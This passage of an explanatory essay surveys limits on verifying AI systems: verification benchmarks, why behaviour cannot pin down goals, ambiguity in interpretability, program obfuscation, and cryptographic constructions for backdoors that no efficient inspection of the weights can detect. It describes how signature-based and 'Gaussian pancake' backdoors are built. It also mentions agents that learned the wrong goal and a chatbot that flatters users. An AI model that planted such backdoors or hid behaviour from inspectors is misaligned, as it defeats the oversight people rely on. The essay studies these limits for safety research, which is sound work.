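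Verifiers are programs, and they have bugs. The competition's organisers penalised α,β-CROWN once and fourth-placed NeuralSAT 94 times for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for the winner. But the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "safe" might do just as well. The organisers eventually want every claim of safety to come with a proof that another program can check.

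### The gap to language models

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and about 13 million times as many as the larger of the vision transformers. Most properties in the competition cover only small changes to one input, or all values of a handful of sensor readings, while a guarantee that a language model never helps with an attack would have to cover every prompt.

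A network's architecture, as well as its size, affects how hard it is to verify. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, fewer than VGG16, but Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that verifiers do not yet scale to the whole model. One reason is that attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and linear bounds on such products tend to be loose. Ladner and Althoff therefore check one layer at a time. They build each layer's input region from sample texts instead of carrying bounds forward from the prompt, so the results for separate layers do not combine into a guarantee about the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does carry bounds through the first of GPT-2's 12 layers and into the second, for five sample texts.

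Better verifiers cannot prove a property that is false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word in a text with a synonym, GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token 21% of the time, so no verifier can prove that the model is robust to synonyms.

### What would the proof say?

Two independent obstacles to verification are the computation a proof requires and the lack of a formal statement to prove. The 40-bit network has a clear property, to output 1 on every input, so the only obstacle is the computation needed to check it. A chatbot that accepts just ten fixed questions would be trivial to check exhaustively, but someone would still have to define which answers count as honest.

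Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no agreed formal definition of alignment exists and that further research will not supply one, because human values resist complete formalisation. Yao adds that any fixed definition of safety will become inadequate as systems gain new abilities. Alignment clearly lacks an agreed definition today, but neither paper proves that it always will. Developers can state some narrower properties, such as the valve property described earlier, without defining alignment.

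Even a modest property of language usually has to be approximated before it can be stated formally. The safeNLP benchmark includes a small classifier that has to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. To specify this property, its designers generated paraphrases of each question, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around these points. The verifier checks that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. But the box may contain points that correspond to no sentence, and it may leave out other ways of asking the question. The proof also covers only the 4,000-parameter classifier, not the much larger model that produces the numbers.

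A second network can also serve as the stand-in. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, one network generates pictures of a car at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from each picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network and checks that the estimate stays close to the request. Developers could state "never gives a harmful answer" in the same way, by requiring a judge network to approve every output. This would give the verifier a precise property to check, but a proof would show only that the judge approves every output, and some of those outputs could still be harmful if the judge makes mistakes.

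## Could complete knowledge of behaviour settle what a system wants?

Nobody can try every prompt on a language model, so testers rely on samples. If a fraction d of inputs cause failures, N random tests all miss them with probability (1 − d)ᴺ. For small d, this probability falls to about 5% when N reaches 3/d, so a million clean tests rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in a million.

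The single bad input of the 40-bit network is far rarer than that, at about one in 1.1 trillion. Ruling it out with 95% confidence would take 3.3 trillion random tests, three times as many as trying every input once. Neither random nor exhaustive testing is feasible for a language model. If one particular ten-token prompt made GPT-2 misbehave, a billion random tests a second since the Big Bang would have had less than a one in 10²⁰ chance of hitting it. Testers would need a way to estimate the rate of rare failures without sampling them.

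Suppose unlimited testing gave someone a complete record of what a system does in every possible situation. The record would settle every semantic property of the system, but it might not settle what the system wants.

### One behaviour, many goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation, and the planner turns the reward function into a policy, the rule that determines what the agent does. Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind an AI that learns what people want by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

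Take a mouse that always goes to the side of the maze with the cheese. At least three combinations of planner and reward produce this policy:

| Planner | Reward for the cheese side | Reward for the empty side | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cheese |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Cheese |
| Goes to the cheese whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Cheese |

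Suppose three mice behave identically in every maze. One wants cheese and is rational, another wants to avoid cheese but always chooses the worst action for that goal, and the third wants nothing. No further observation of their behaviour would let us tell them apart. More generally, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner outputs that policy whatever the reward.

The choice matters because a person who wants to help the mouse should bring more cheese in the first case and take the cheese away in the second. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function compatible with the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

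The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue that this does not help:

1. Applying a planner to its reward gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra instructions turn the policy into a pair like the third mouse's, with a planner that ignores rewards and a reward of zero. This pair is therefore close to the simplest possible.
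3. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions. In the mouse's case, it means replacing "highest" with "lowest" and 1 with −1. Simplicity therefore can't separate a goal from its opposite.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complex, because it has to specify the agent's biases. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

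The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could be invented to give the intended pair the shortest description. Counting running time as well as length doesn't make simplicity identify the intended pair either. The fourth step is a conjecture about humans and may fail for some machines. If a chess program really is a short search procedure plus the goal of winning, that pair could be about as simple as any other. But the goal of losing, paired with a procedure that searches for the worst way to achieve it, would be equally simple.

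### When the planner is known

Inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour, usually avoids this problem by assuming a planner. Even then, more than one reward fits the behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, since every policy is then equally good.

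An agent that sometimes makes worse choices reveals more, because how often it makes each choice indicates how strongly it prefers that choice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied such agents when the amount of randomness in their choices is known. If there are n situations with k actions each, the reward consists of nk numbers. The agent's policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities of the actions in each situation add up to 1. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each situation.

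These free numbers reflect an ambiguity about whether an agent wants something for its immediate reward or for what it leads to. Suppose two couriers can each take a job with an immediate reward of 7, or collect a parcel and then either deliver or dump it at the next step. Both value a reward one step away at 90% of its size. The first gets 10 for delivering the parcel and nothing for collecting or dumping it. The second gets 9 for collecting it, nothing for delivering it and −10 for dumping it. Collecting the parcel is worth 9 to each of them, so both choose it over the job, and both then deliver the parcel because delivering beats dumping by 10.

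The difference appears if the couriers become less patient and value a reward one step away at half its size. The first now values the parcel at 5 and takes the other job, while the second still values it at 9. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behaviour under two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine a fixed reward up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour.

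The environments have to differ in the right way. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two small grid worlds in which a reward learned in one also works in the other, but not the reverse. Even unlimited feedback in the less informative world doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the most informative environments. The method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than others, but its main guarantee assumes that the agent is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness.

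Behaviour in a single environment can be very misleading about what a system wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards can fit the same behaviour in one environment but disagree as much as possible in another, however slightly the environments differ. Their result covers rewards that depend on an action's outcome. For example, suppose one agent gains a million for heads and loses a million for tails, and another does the reverse. With a fair coin, both are indifferent to a toss. If the coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, a toss is worth 2,000 to the first and −2,000 to the second.

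Skalse and Abate also examined what happens when the assumed planner is slightly wrong. If the inferred reward has to rank every policy correctly, the two standard models of noisy choice tolerate mistakes only about the amount of noise, and the model of a perfectly rational agent tolerates none. If the reward only has to identify the best policy, one of the noisy models tolerates more kinds of mistake, but not a wrong discount rate.

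Developers can vary a trained network's environment far more easily than a person's. But they don't know the network's planner, because training shaped it along with whatever goal the network has. Testing in more environments cannot make up for this, because the rational and anti-rational mice behave identically in all of them.

### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent's algorithm may reveal a goal that its actions do not. In their example, Alice holds a full house at poker and must call or fold against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She calls, which could fit either of two goals. If she wants the money, her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, her algorithm estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below 50%.

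This works if the labels in the algorithm mean what they appear to mean. A trained network has no labels, so researchers have to infer the algorithm from its weights, and more than one algorithm may fit them.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

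They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for places where the network might be running them. They tested each one by copying internal values from the network's run on one input into its run on another and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 distinct mappings between them and the network.

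As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Many explanations may fit because XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. But a network trained on a more realistic task, telling handwritten 0s from 1s, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

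Some of this multiplicity is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that explanations can't be unique if their level of detail can vary. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by holding the type of explanation fixed. But they counted the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, which matters less for goals than two different algorithms would.

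Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, obtained a more general result by allowing any reversible mapping between a network's internal values and an algorithm's variables. Under some technical assumptions, including that different inputs always produce different internal values, every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs it. Roughly, a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from the internal values and supply whatever value the algorithm requires, so the mapping performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

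In one of their experiments, the task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm picks a name based on the order of the names. With complex mappings, it matched language models perfectly on the copying test, even untrained models with random weights. On a different task, complex mappings scored over 80% on small random networks.

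The result is less damaging in practice than in theory. The mappings failed on sentences with names that were not in the training data, which suggests that they had partly memorised the examples. Linear mappings, which can only rotate or reflect the internal values, came close to a perfect match only after the model was fully trained. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a variable of this kind non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. This is some reason to restrict the mappings, but as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a principled rule for how complex a mapping should be.

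### Does the ambiguity matter?

One reply is that safety depends only on what a system does. If two accounts of its goal imply the same behaviour on every input, then either both describe a safe system or neither does. This seems right for a fixed system whose behaviour is completely known. But people usually ask about goals because they have seen only part of a system's behaviour and want to predict the rest.

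Agarwal cites agents trained to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the end. The agents learned to reach the end, not to get the coin. Agarwal offers this as evidence that systems can behave identically on every input and still differ in alignment. The example shows only that systems can behave identically in training and still differ in this way, because an agent that wanted the coin would behave differently if someone moved it. This kind of ambiguity is dangerous, but the right test can resolve it.

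Goals that no test can distinguish become important if the system changes. If someone repaired the second mouse's planner but left its reward unchanged, the mouse would start running away from the cheese. Developers retrain models and give them better tools for planning, so a record of the old model's behaviour may not predict how the new one behaves.

Another reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann themselves recommend, is to add the missing assumptions openly. People constantly attribute goals to one another and often agree, so they must already share assumptions about what counts as rational. A developer might assume, for example, that an AI system that reaches the same outcome by many different routes is not doing so by mistake. That would rule out the anti-rational mouse, but it would not settle every case. A chatbot that agrees with a user's false claim may be aiming to please, or it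 may not know the claim is false. Still, other people can examine and dispute a stated assumption more easily than one hidden in a method.

A goal may also be a fact about a system's structure that researchers can find by restricting which explanations they accept. On this view, Sutter and colleagues' result is a reason to demand more of an explanation than a perfect score on familiar examples. The explanation should also use simple mappings and correctly predict the effects of interventions in new settings. Sen Sharma and colleagues' experiment partly meets this standard, because copying internal states made the model carry out the same step in a different programming language. Passing such tests makes an explanation more credible but does not prove it is the only one, and a network could also fail them because someone deliberately obfuscated it.

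## Does reading the weights reveal more than testing?

Anyone who can read the weights of the 40-bit network can find its bad input from their signs, while a tester may need more than a trillion runs. But someone could rewrite the network so that it behaves exactly as before and reading its weights no longer reveals the input. Cryptographers use the term obfuscation for rewriting a program so that its code reveals as little as possible. How much an obfuscator can hide determines how much an inspector with white-box access can learn that a tester with black-box access cannot.

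Ad hoc methods of obfuscating code have a poor record. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022) reports that attackers broke all 97 obfuscated programs submitted to a 2021 contest. The theory concerns what any obfuscator could achieve, including ones not yet invented.

### Code that reveals only behaviour

An ideal obfuscator would rewrite a program so that its code is no more useful to an inspector than a sealed box that runs it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues call this a virtual black box in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first presented in 2001). The rewritten program must compute the same function as the original, be at most polynomially larger, and meet a secrecy condition. The condition is that for every efficient inspector who reads the new code and answers "yes" or "no", some efficient tester who only runs the program answers "yes" with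 almost the same probability.

The condition covers only yes-or-no answers because no obfuscator could meet a broader one. An inspector has a working copy of the program and could give that copy as the answer. A tester can produce a copy only if a reasonable number of runs is enough to work out the whole function, and for many functions it isn't.

Barak and colleagues proved that virtual black-box obfuscation cannot work for every program. If it did, a developer could always make white-box access useless for deciding whether a network has a given property.

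### A secret that no rewriting can protect

The proof uses two programs that share two secret random strings, a and b, each perhaps 128 bits long. Program C outputs b if its input is a, and all zeros otherwise. Program D takes another program's code as input, runs that program on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an inspector has obfuscated versions of C and D. The inspector can run D on C's code without understanding either program. C still returns b on input a, however scrambled its code is, so D outputs 1. If someone had replaced C with a program that always outputs zeros, D would output 0 (unless b were all zeros). The inspector can therefore tell the real C from the replacement.

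A tester can't tell C from the dummy, because running C on any input other than a gives only zeros, as the dummy would. The tester doesn't have C's code to give to D, and D outputs 1 for any other program only if that program happens to output b on a. A billion runs would have less than a one in 10²⁹ chance of guessing either secret.

Barak and colleagues then join C and D into a single program, with an extra input bit that selects which of the two runs. For programs with inputs of a fixed length, such as networks, the obfuscated code of C may then be too long for D to take as input. They therefore use a version of D that gives out the bits of a in encrypted form, carries out logical operations on encrypted bits, and checks at the end whether an encrypted result equals b. An inspector can use this D to evaluate C on the input a, one logic gate at a time, without seeing a. The encryption requires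 one-way functions, but any efficient obfuscator of this kind would provide one, so the proof that efficient obfuscators are impossible needs no unproved assumption.

A stronger version of the result describes a family of programs for which the gap is much larger. An inspector can quickly reconstruct a member's original source code from any program that behaves the same way, while a tester can't predict even one particular bit of that code noticeably better than by tossing a coin. If factoring is hard, such programs exist even among threshold circuits of constant depth, which are in effect neural networks with a fixed number of layers whose units output 0 or 1.

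### What the impossibility promises an inspector

The theorem shows that no obfuscator can protect every program, but it doesn't guarantee that an inspector will learn anything about a given program. The inspector in the proof knows the program's design in advance, including which half to feed to the other, and Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived".

Goldwasser and Kalai argue in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* that the impossibility of obfuscation extends to many natural programs if the inspector has side information. This result is more encouraging for inspection. An auditor of a trained network might well have side information, such as the training data, but the theorem doesn't show that it would be the right kind.

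On the other hand, some secrets are easy to protect. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) describes a scheme for programs that respond to a single secret input. The program stores a hash of the secret, a scrambled value that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It hashes each input and responds if the hashes match. Under an idealised model of the hash function, reading the code reveals nothing useful about the secret beyond what running the program would.

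The 40-bit network responds to a single input, so its owner could protect the bad input this way. An inspector would see that the network compares a hash with a stored value, and might reasonably refuse to approve it. But to find the bad input, the inspector would have to try inputs one by one, just as a tester would.

### The best obfuscation possible

Hiding the existence of a secret requires a more general method. Barak and colleagues proposed indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), a weaker goal that their impossibility proof does not rule out. An obfuscator achieves iO if, for any two programs of the same size that compute the same function, no polynomial-time test can determine which one was obfuscated, even when given both originals.

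Jain and colleagues illustrate the idea with a polynomial. The formula (x + y)¹⁶ − (x − y)¹⁶ expands into a sum of eight terms, so there are at least two ways to compute the same polynomial. Expanding every formula in full would hide which one somebody started with, but with many variables the expansion can be far too long to write down. iO instead produces a version of manageable length. Two formulas for the same polynomial may give different-looking outputs, but nobody can efficiently tell which output came from which formula.

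iO therefore hides structural differences between programs that behave alike. Suppose someone wrote a program for each of the three mice that behave identically but differ in what they want. If the programs were the same size, no efficient inspector could tell from an obfuscated version which mouse it came from. It is less clear what this means for the goal. The obfuscated program is a new program with workings of its own, and on the structural reading it may not have the original's goal, or any goal.

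Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that efficient iO is also the best obfuscation possible, in the sense that it leaks only what every equivalent program of the same size would leak. Suppose an inspector learns something from the obfuscated version of one program. Someone who holds any other equivalent program of that size can learn the same thing from it by running the obfuscator on it and examining the result in the same way, because no efficient test can tell the two obfuscated versions apart.

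Even the best possible obfuscation may hide little. Anyone who has a program equivalent to Barak and colleagues' counterexample can recover the counterexample's source code, so iO can't protect it. Goldwasser and Rothblum give another example, in which the obfuscated program has to be an ordered decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that reads the input bits in a fixed order and never goes back. Each function has a unique smallest diagram, which is easy to compute from any other diagram for it. If a function responds only to a single secret input, anyone can read that input off the smallest diagram, so no rewriting within this format can hide it.

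The protection holds only against efficient inspectors. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that if an efficient obfuscator could produce outputs that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not tell apart, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, even if the obfuscator handled only simple logical formulas. Most complexity theorists believe this hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on NP, is infinite, so such an obfuscator is very unlikely to exist.

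### Two programs that differ on one input

The definition of iO covers only programs with identical behaviour, so it does not immediately apply to the 40-bit network and its honest twin, which disagree on one input. Boyle, Chung and Pass, in *On Extractability Obfuscation*, proved that it protects such pairs too, provided that the input on which they differ is hard to find. Their proof turns any inspector who can tell the obfuscated versions apart into a method for finding that input:

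1. Build a hybrid network that behaves like the bad network on inputs that start with 0 and like the honest one on inputs that start with 1. Pad all three to the same size.
2. If the bad input starts with 0, the hybrid behaves exactly like the bad network. By the definition of iO, the inspector can't tell those two apart, and so must be able to tell the hybrid from the honest network.
3. If the bad input starts with 1, the hybrid behaves exactly like the honest network, and the inspector can only tell it from the bad one.
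4. Obfuscate the three networks many times and record which pairs the inspector can tell apart. This reveals the first bit of the bad input. Repeat the process within the correct half to find the second bit, and so on.

After 40 rounds, the search has found the whole bad input. The same argument works for any input length and for programs that differ on a polynomial number of inputs. It fails if they differ on many more inputs, because each difference may then contribute too little to the inspector's success for the search to detect.

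The search for the bad input starts from the two original networks, not their obfuscated versions. The theorem alone therefore offers no protection if the bad input is easy to find in the original code, as it is in the 40-bit network, where the signs of the weights reveal it. A third network can extend the protection to this case. It applies a one-way function to its input and misbehaves if the result equals a stored value. If the one-way function never gives two inputs the same result, and the stored value is computed from the same bad input, this network behaves exactly like the readable one. Finding the bad input from the third network's code would require inverting the one-way function, so its obfuscated version is indistinguishable from the honest twin's. By the definition of iO, it is also indistinguishable from the obfuscated version of the readable network, because the two networks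 behave identically. The readable network, once padded and obfuscated, is therefore indistinguishable from the obfuscated honest twin too.

A sound and complete verifier would have to tell the two obfuscated networks apart, accepting the honest one and rejecting the bad one. No tractable verifier can do this, so none can be both sound and complete on programs like these, even with white-box access. Someone could use indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) this way to hide a backdoor in a network.

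Forty bits are too few for real security, because an inspector can still run the obfuscated network on every input. With 128 bits, trying every input at a billion a second would take nearly 800 billion times the age of the universe. Prompts easily reach this length, since ten random tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary amount to about 156 bits.

A verifier can still be sound if it rejects every program that it can't understand. It is then incomplete, since it also rejects honest programs that someone has obfuscated. The owner of such a program may be able to supply the original code, but a trained network usually has no more readable version.

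### Building an obfuscator

For years, nobody knew whether iO could exist for all programs. The first candidate appeared in 2013, and researchers repeatedly broke and repaired it and its successors. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave the first construction whose security follows from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes.

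It used four assumptions, and a later version needs only three. Each states that some problem is infeasible:

- Someone solves a system of linear equations and corrupts a small fraction of the answers. The problem is to tell the answers from random numbers.
- Someone stretches a short random string into a longer one, with each new bit depending on only a few of the old ones. The problem is to tell the longer string from a truly random one.
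- The remaining problem concerns hidden exponents in groups built from elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could solve it, so this construction would not survive one.

The security proofs for general-purpose iO in effect check that two programs agree one input at a time, as Jain and Jin explain in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence*. The guarantee therefore weakens by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the input, and the underlying problems have to be correspondingly harder to compensate. Jain and Jin avoid this loss when there is a short mathematical proof that the two programs are equivalent.

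Nobody can use iO on a real network today. Schneier's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) called that year's result "not even remotely close to being practical", with simple calculations taking days. In 2022, Jain and colleagues still listed an efficient implementation as an open problem.

The most concrete figures come from Machina iO, an Ethereum Foundation team building a different kind of obfuscator on newer and less tested assumptions. Obfuscating a 4-bit circuit with it can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file, according to Zero Knowledge's podcast summary *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*. A program with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so anyone could test it on all of them in less time than it takes to download the file.

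Even these figures are for an incomplete prototype. In his slides, *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, Suegami notes that the prototype encrypts a built-in key and not the whole circuit, omits a step needed for full iO, and may use settings that are too optimistic for security. The team's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, targeted the third quarter of 2026 for obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits.

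The design has improved since then. The June 2026 revision of the team's paper, *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025), estimates that a new method makes one step of the calculation at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. That step now takes less than 10⁻³¹% of the estimated running time, but the paper still describes iO as far from practical.

General-purpose iO requires so much computation that it is implausible anyone will soon use it to disguise a language model. This does not weaken the theoretical point, which requires only that such programs exist and that a polynomial-time procedure can produce them. That much computation is also needed only to hide whether a bad input exists, since a hash function, which ordinary computers evaluate all the time, is enough to hide which input is bad.

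### When the code helps

Barak and colleagues also asked whether Rice's theorem has a counterpart for circuits, which always halt. A direct translation fails because some semantic properties of circuits are easy to decide. For example, running a circuit on the input 000 shows whether it outputs 0 there, and this requires only black-box access. They therefore conjectured that if an efficient algorithm can decide a semantic property of every circuit by reading it, an efficient algorithm can also decide that property with only black-box access. Researchers now call this conjecture the Black-Box Hypothesis.

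The hypothesis is hard to settle because proving it would also prove that P and NP differ. If P equalled NP, an inspector could quickly determine from a circuit's code whether any input makes it misbehave, while a tester could still miss a single bad input. In *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) conjecture that the hypothesis is false only if this kind of search is easy. As evidence, they show that certain counterexamples, including some properties that depend only on how many inputs produce each output, would make it easy. "Never misbehaves" is a property of this kind because it means that the number of bad inputs is zero.

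If they are right and the search is hard, reading the code never turns an intractable decision about a semantic property into a tractable one, as long as the verifier has to be right about every circuit. But an inspector may know that a program comes from a restricted family, and Barak and colleagues proved that a version of the hypothesis for such families is false if one-way functions exist. In their family of programs that give away their source, one hidden bit is easy to compute from the code of any equivalent program but infeasible to predict by testing. That bit is a semantic property because programs in the family that behave alike share it.

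White-box access, meaning the ability to read a program's code or weights, gives an inspector a decisive advantage on some families of programs. It gives no efficient advantage on others, such as obfuscated programs with a single well-hidden bad input. Barak and colleagues joke that programs are naturally unintelligible and that programmers have to work hard to keep them readable. Ordinary training doesn't try to make networks readable, but it doesn't run an obfuscator either. How much a trained network's weights can reveal depends on which kind of program training produces.

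## Can a backdoor be hidden so that no efficient inspection finds it?

Whoever trains a network chooses its architecture, data and random numbers, and so partly controls what an inspector can learn from its weights. A dishonest trainer can use that control to plant a backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that, if certain mathematical problems are hard, some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient inspection, even one with full access to the weights. The strongest proofs cover only particular kinds of network.

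### A bank and a dishonest trainer

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The bank can measure the network's accuracy on past applications it kept back. But the company may have built the network so that a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, gets it approved. The company could then sell these changes to applicants.

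Their framework has three algorithms:

- **Train** is the honest method. It takes data and random numbers and returns a network.
- **Backdoor** is the dishonest method. It returns a network and a secret key.
- **Activate** takes an input and the key, and returns a nearby input on which the network gives the opposite answer.

A guessing game defines what it means for a backdoor to be undetectable. Someone tosses a coin to choose between running Train and Backdoor, then gives the resulting network to an inspector, who knows both algorithms but not the key and must guess which one ran. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time inspector can guess correctly with probability more than negligibly above one half, where "negligibly" means by an amount that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as the key gets longer. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for inspectors with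 black-box access, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for those with white-box access.

The definition compares two random processes, not two particular networks. Honest training uses random numbers, so it can produce many different networks from the same data. If it could produce only one, an inspector could repeat the training and compare the weights. Undetectability also depends on the training method, because a network that looks normal for one method may look suspicious for another. A backdoored network must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, or the bank's accuracy test would expose it.

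### A backdoor that queries cannot find

A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check with the matching public key. Goldwasser and colleagues use signatures to add a backdoor to any network. The new network treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives the answer specified in the message. Otherwise it gives the original network's answer.

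Anyone who found an input on which the two networks disagree would have forged a signature. No efficient tester can do that, so the backdoor is black-box undetectable. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is enough to build a signature scheme.

An inspector who reads the weights can't find a bad input either, because the network contains only the public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. A simpler backdoor that opened when certain digits of the input added up to a stored value would lack this protection, because anyone who read the value could use it. The signature backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who has seen many altered applications still can't alter a new one to trigger the backdoor.

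However, someone who reads the network may be able to tell that it has a backdoor, because the signature check has to be somewhere in the architecture and a loan classifier has no obvious need for one. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version of the check that takes only four layers and looks more like an ordinary trained network, but they could not prove that it is undetectable.

### Hiding the backdoor in the random numbers

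A white-box undetectable backdoor must leave no suspicious component in the network. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for random Fourier features, a training method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by random weights drawn from a bell curve, sums the products, adds a random shift, and takes the cosine. Training adjusts only the output layer, which computes a weighted sum of the cosines and outputs "yes" if the sum is positive.

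The dishonest trainer changes only how the random weights are drawn. The key is a list of numbers to add to an input, and the trainer draws the weights so that adding it shifts every cosine by some whole number of turns plus a half. For example, a unit that computes cos(2πt) outputs 0.81 when t is 0.1. If the key adds 3.5 to t, the unit outputs cos(2π × 3.6), which is −0.81. Every other unit's output also changes sign, so the weighted sum changes sign and the answer flips, unless the sum was almost zero. The key can also be sparse, with only about √d nonzero entries, or even fewer, for a network with d inputs, so with 10,000 inputs it might alter only 100.

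The weights of each unit in an honest network are a point in a high-dimensional space, and together these points form a round cloud. In a backdoored network, the points lie on thin parallel sheets, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". The sheets are so close together that the cloud looks round to anyone who doesn't know the direction in which they are stacked.

Telling the sheets from the cloud is a version of the Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) problem, where the task is to distinguish a hidden repeating pattern, blurred by noise, from pure randomness. An efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on such problems being hard.

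The proof shows how to use any successful inspector to solve CLWE. Suppose someone has a batch of weights and wants to know whether they came from the cloud or the sheets. They can use the weights as a hidden layer, train the output layer as usual and give the finished network to the inspector. If the inspector can tell backdoored networks from honestly trained ones, its answer also identifies where the weights came from.

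The trainer can therefore hand over the weights, the training data and even the random numbers without exposing the backdoor. The trainer did run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and could prove it, so the bank would also have to check where the random numbers came from.

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an application before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other to get the key.

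Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. The weights vary slightly more along one secret direction than along others. Moving an input in that direction raises the network's output, so the backdoor can change a "no" to a "yes" but not the reverse. Detecting the direction is a case of the statistical problem of sparse principal component analysis. This problem is assumed to be hard based on a conjecture that no efficient method can find a moderately large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

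### Certifying robustness

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong, and a network is robust if it has none. Suppose a training method always produces robust networks, but someone has a white-box undetectable backdoor for it that gives every input an adversarial example. An efficient robustness verifier must accept honestly trained and backdoored networks at almost the same rate, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. If the verifier is also sound, meaning that it accepts only robust networks, it rejects every backdoored network. It must then reject almost all the honestly trained ones too, even though they are robust.

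This result is stronger in one respect than the NP-hardness of verification, which doesn't establish how many networks are hard to verify. The verifier fails on almost every honest network the method produces. But the result applies only to training methods that someone can backdoor in this way, so it doesn't conflict with the robustness proofs that practical verifiers have found for other networks.

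It also requires the honest networks to be robust, and those with random Fourier features may not be. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in the backdoored networks than the key provides, so the key gives its holder no advantage. The same method must also work on honest networks, because otherwise it would detect the backdoor. A verifier that rejects these honest networks may therefore be right. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that ordinary adversarial examples need much larger changes than their key makes.

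### Deep networks and unlimited inspectors

Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor by how much more its holder can do than anyone else. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three constraints:

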